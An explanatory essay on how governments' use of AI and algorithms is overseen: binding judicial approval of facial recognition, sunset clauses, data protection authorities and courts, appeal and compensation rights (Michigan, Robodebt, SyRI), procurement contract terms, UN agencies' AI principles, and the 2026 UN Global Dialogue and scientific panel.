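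The Allegheny result suggests that Green is too pessimistic about human reviewers. His conclusion still holds, though, because an agency that relies on human review ought to know whether its own reviewers catch errors, and few agencies seem to find out. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up to assess the evidence on AI, notes that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement.

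The effect of human review needn't be hard to measure. Britain's benefits ministry could publish how often its staff reject the low-risk requests it mixes in with those its model flags. If staff reject both at nearly the same rate, either the model or their judgement adds very little.

### Permission that runs out

The EU's approval rule for live facial recognition by police is stricter than its rule on assessments because the decision of the judge or independent authority is binding, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* page. The approval must limit the time, place and people sought. If police start in an emergency and the judge then refuses, they must stop at once and delete what they collected.

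The rules are looser for recordings than for live identification. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the ban covers live identification, while the Act treats searches of earlier footage separately. Police who search recordings for a suspect can get permission up to 48 hours afterwards, and they don't need it for a first identification based on verifiable facts about the offence. The same camera and software can come under either set of rules, depending on when officers run the search.

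Judges may also approve almost everything. The US court that authorises surveillance of foreign agents granted more than 33,900 government requests between 1979 and 2012 and refused 11. Critics call it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied that in three months of 2013, the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of requests. The court normally hears only the government, but the share of requests changed still shows whether authorisation has any effect better than the share refused does. Any judge who approves police searches could publish this figure.

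An expiry date requires the agency to justify continuing to use a system. France set one for a trial tied to the Paris Olympics. A 2023 law let police and transport operators test software that looks for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, without face recognition, until 31 March 2025. An independent committee had to evaluate the trial. It reported that the software produced 270 alerts about abandoned objects at stations run by the national railway, of which 62% were false and only 21 were relevant.

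French legislators voted to extend the trial anyway. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the transport bill that contained it, and the government moved it to a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics. The deadline forced publication of the results and another vote, but it didn't make politicians give the results much weight.

The most direct way to address function creep is to require approval for each new purpose. Since 2018, Oakland, California, has required city departments to get the council's approval before buying surveillance technology or using existing technology for a new purpose. Under a rule like this, the immigration service couldn't get the festival cameras' face-matching module switched on by phoning the events office.

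### Regulators, auditors and courts

| Overseer | Who can start a case | What it can order | A result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Anyone whose data an agency uses, or the authority itself | A stop to the processing, deletion and, in some countries, fines on public bodies | The Dutch authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022 |
| Equality body | Anyone who suspects discrimination, and usually the body itself | Often nothing, though it can give an opinion or join a court case | The British body argued against London's face-recognition policy, and the claim failed |
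| Audit office | The office itself, sometimes at parliament's request | Nothing, but parliament can act on the findings | In 2022 Dutch auditors examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed basic requirements |
| Court | People with a legal interest and, in some countries, campaign groups | An end to the system or the law behind it, and damages | Judges ended SyRI in 2020, six years after parliament passed the law |

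Fines deter a ministry less than a company. The Dutch tax authority paid its fines from one public account into another, and taxpayers bore the cost. An order to stop is more useful, but it can be held up in court. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned software that the national employment service planned to use to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work. A court lifted the ban that December, but three years later a higher court set aside that ruling and sent the case back.

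Data protection authorities seem to look beyond paperwork. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European authorities, which found that human rights considerations effectively guided those decisions.

The EU AI Act also lets anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken it complain to the national regulator, even if the system didn't affect them. The regulator has to take complaints into account in its work, but needn't resolve each one. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can demand the documents that the Act requires an agency to keep. According to the European Union, the 2026 amendments clarify which bodies have this power and how they and the regulators should cooperate.

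The amendments could also help agencies that, like Britain's benefits ministry, lack the personal data to test for bias. The Act's permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, for these tests used to cover only companies that supply high-risk systems, but now also covers the agencies that use them. The data must be strictly necessary, and the agency must delete them promptly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the change doesn't require anyone to run the tests.

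### Notice, reasons, appeal and compensation

Most of these bodies act slowly and deal with whole systems. A claimant whose payments have stopped needs faster help, starting with a letter that reaches her.

Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency accused about 40,000 people of fraud without a human check. Officially, everyone received notice and a chance to answer, but the software sent its questions to online accounts that many had stopped using and treated silence as a reason to find against them. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount. When the state reviewed 22,427 of the decisions, it found that 93% were wrong.

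EU law will require agencies to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this among the duties with a grace period. Weaker notice rules apply to police systems. People significantly affected by a decision will also be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

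A claimant can appeal only if the reason she is given is specific enough to answer. She can't respond to "Our checks found irregularities," but if she is told "Your employer reported a different address on 3 March," she can send a copy of her lease the same afternoon. The specific reason also doesn't reveal the fraud score.

Data protection law lets people object to significant decisions that software makes alone and ask for a person to review them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. A welfare office whose staff accept nearly every flag the software raises might fall under the same rule. In 2025 the court added that people have a right to an understandable explanation of how the software used their data, and that companies claiming trade secrecy must let a regulator or judge assess the claim.

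An appeal protects people much better if payments continue until it ends. Suppose an office stops a benefit of €900 a month and takes seven months to hear the case. A claimant who wins gets €6,300 back, but she may have lost her flat in the third month. If the office keeps paying, it may never recover the money from someone who turns out to be a fraudster. When the benefit pays the rent, though, the office can usually bear that loss more easily than a family can bear losing its home.

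Compensation tends to arrive late and after a scandal. Australia's 2020 settlement over Robodebt included A$112 million on top of refunds, an average of about A$260 for each of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Netherlands offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each. Someone who lost only a few weeks' benefit will rarely sue, because a lawyer costs more than the claim is worth. Group claims help, and so would a fixed payment that agencies automatically owe whenever they reverse a wrongful decision to stop someone's benefit.

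### Contracts with suppliers

None of this oversight works if the agency can't inspect its own software. Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's formula, and neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculations. The teachers sued. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial, and the district settled, agreeing not to fire teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

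A buyer can avoid this by writing access into the contract. Amsterdam drafted standard terms for algorithms in 2020, and the European Commission has supported model clauses along similar lines. For a fraud score or a camera system, the important terms would be:

- The agency and its auditors can inspect the model, the test results and the logs, and can show them to a court.
- The supplier may not use the agency's data for other customers or products.
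- New functions stay out of the system until the agency approves them in writing.
- The supplier deletes its copies when the contract ends, and the agency can end it early if the system fails an agreed test.

These terms are weak because only the buyer can enforce them. A police force that wants the extra function won't object when the supplier offers it. Small governments may lack the bargaining power to get the terms at all. *Power, Rights and AI* (2026), by the civil society network Forus, reports warnings that public buyers who can't assess a system independently become dependent on foreign vendors. It argues that governments should test procurement against their human rights obligations from the start.

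### Rules for UN agencies

In 2022, UN bodies adopted ten principles for their own use of AI: avoidance of harm; defined purpose, necessity and proportionality; safety; fairness; sustainability; privacy; human oversight; transparency; accountability; and inclusion of affected people. The second is close to the test that European courts apply to police, and is stricter than anything in ITU's published marking scheme. But the principles govern AI that UN bodies build, buy or use, so they don't cover outside projects that enter a UN competition, such as China Mobile's camera platform.

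The Secretary-General's guidance on human rights due diligence for digital technology followed in 2024. It treats due diligence as a continuing process in which an agency finds out whom a technology could harm, acts on what it learns, tracks whether the measures work, and tells people about them. This suits a refugee register better than a single assessment does, because the main danger may come years later from a government that holds a copy.

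Each agency applies the rules to itself. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024) describes agencies adopting AI separately, with tools such as a checklist from the UN's intellectual property agency for assessing the risks of commercial products. The main problem it describes is duplicated effort, but under this decentralised system two agencies could also reach opposite conclusions about the same fingerprint scanner.

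Complaints go to the agency as well. A refugee can ask UNHCR to correct or delete her data under its own privacy policy, or report staff misconduct to its inspector general. She usually can't sue, because UN bodies have immunity in national courts. This immunity held even after peacekeepers introduced cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN declared the victims' legal claims "not receivable" in 2013, and US courts upheld its immunity.

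Without immunity, a hostile government could use its courts to harass aid workers. But immunity doesn't rule out an independent complaints body. INTERPOL, which also has immunity in many countries, has a commission that can issue binding orders for it to correct or delete a person's data. UN agencies that keep biometric registers could set up a similar body.

### What the UN panel and the Global Dialogue said

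The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries. Some speakers addressed state use of AI. Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres demanded that humans make, and answer for, every high-stakes decision in justice, healthcare and policing.

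The official outcome was much more general. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: that AI holds promise if countries weigh the risks, that divides between countries persist, that governments must consider human rights throughout a system's life, and that nobody can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions policing, welfare or border control. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked for far more, including impact assessments before use and bans on mass biometric surveillance and social scoring.

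Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, complain that the discussion largely omitted domestic surveillance and that the UN has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They also object to the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, which underlies most "AI for Good" lists. The United States did not attend. In fairness, a two-day meeting of 163 delegations was unlikely to criticise particular governments, and its organisers did invite the critics. A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

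The scientific panel presented its first report at the same meeting and was blunter. The panel finds that AI has expanded the capacity of governments and businesses for population-scale surveillance and control. It also finds that many systems that make decisions about people are too opaque for courts to assign responsibility, which makes it harder to get a remedy when someone's rights are violated.

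The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that they rarely include a way to measure whether they work. It calls the evidence of their real-world effectiveness thin and warns that governance could become symbolic. These concerns apply to most of the mechanisms described here. The UN resolution that created the panel barred it from military AI, so it can't examine the military uses of a dual-use system such as a border drone.

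The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. The dilemma is real for the most advanced models, but it is a poor excuse for lacking evidence about a fraud score, which an agency can test on a few thousand old cases before using it on new ones.

### Delay, expense and police secrets

Oversight can overload the people who do it. San Diego passed a strict surveillance ordinance in 2022 and then found that it covered more than 300 technologies already in use, many of them mundane. The volunteer board that reviewed them couldn't keep up, and the council narrowed the rules in 2024. Starting with new purchases and with tools that identify people would shorten the queue.

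Some spending on oversight pays for itself. The hypothetical welfare office that flagged 11,200 claims spent €100 on each check and lost €370,000 a year. Suppose staff first spent 20 minutes reading each file. This would take about 3,700 hours and cost roughly €140,000 in wages. If they cleared a third of the claims, all of them honest, the office would avoid about €373,000 in checks. It would still lose money on the software, but €233,000 less, and more than 3,700 people would avoid an investigation. If the staff cleared almost nobody, as the Polish clerks did, the €140,000 would be wasted.

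Police have the strongest objection to publicity, because some methods stop working once suspects know about them. But several overseers can work without it. Under the EU AI Act, the documents for a system that police developed themselves can stay on police premises, where inspectors with security clearance read them. A judge can approve a watchlist in private.

When oversight is confidential, a person on the watchlist can't correct a mistake that only the police and the judge have seen. In national security cases, British courts reduce this problem by appointing a lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the absent person, but generally can't discuss the evidence with them. A permanently appointed lawyer could do the same when police apply to use face recognition. The number of people wrongly stopped can still be made public.
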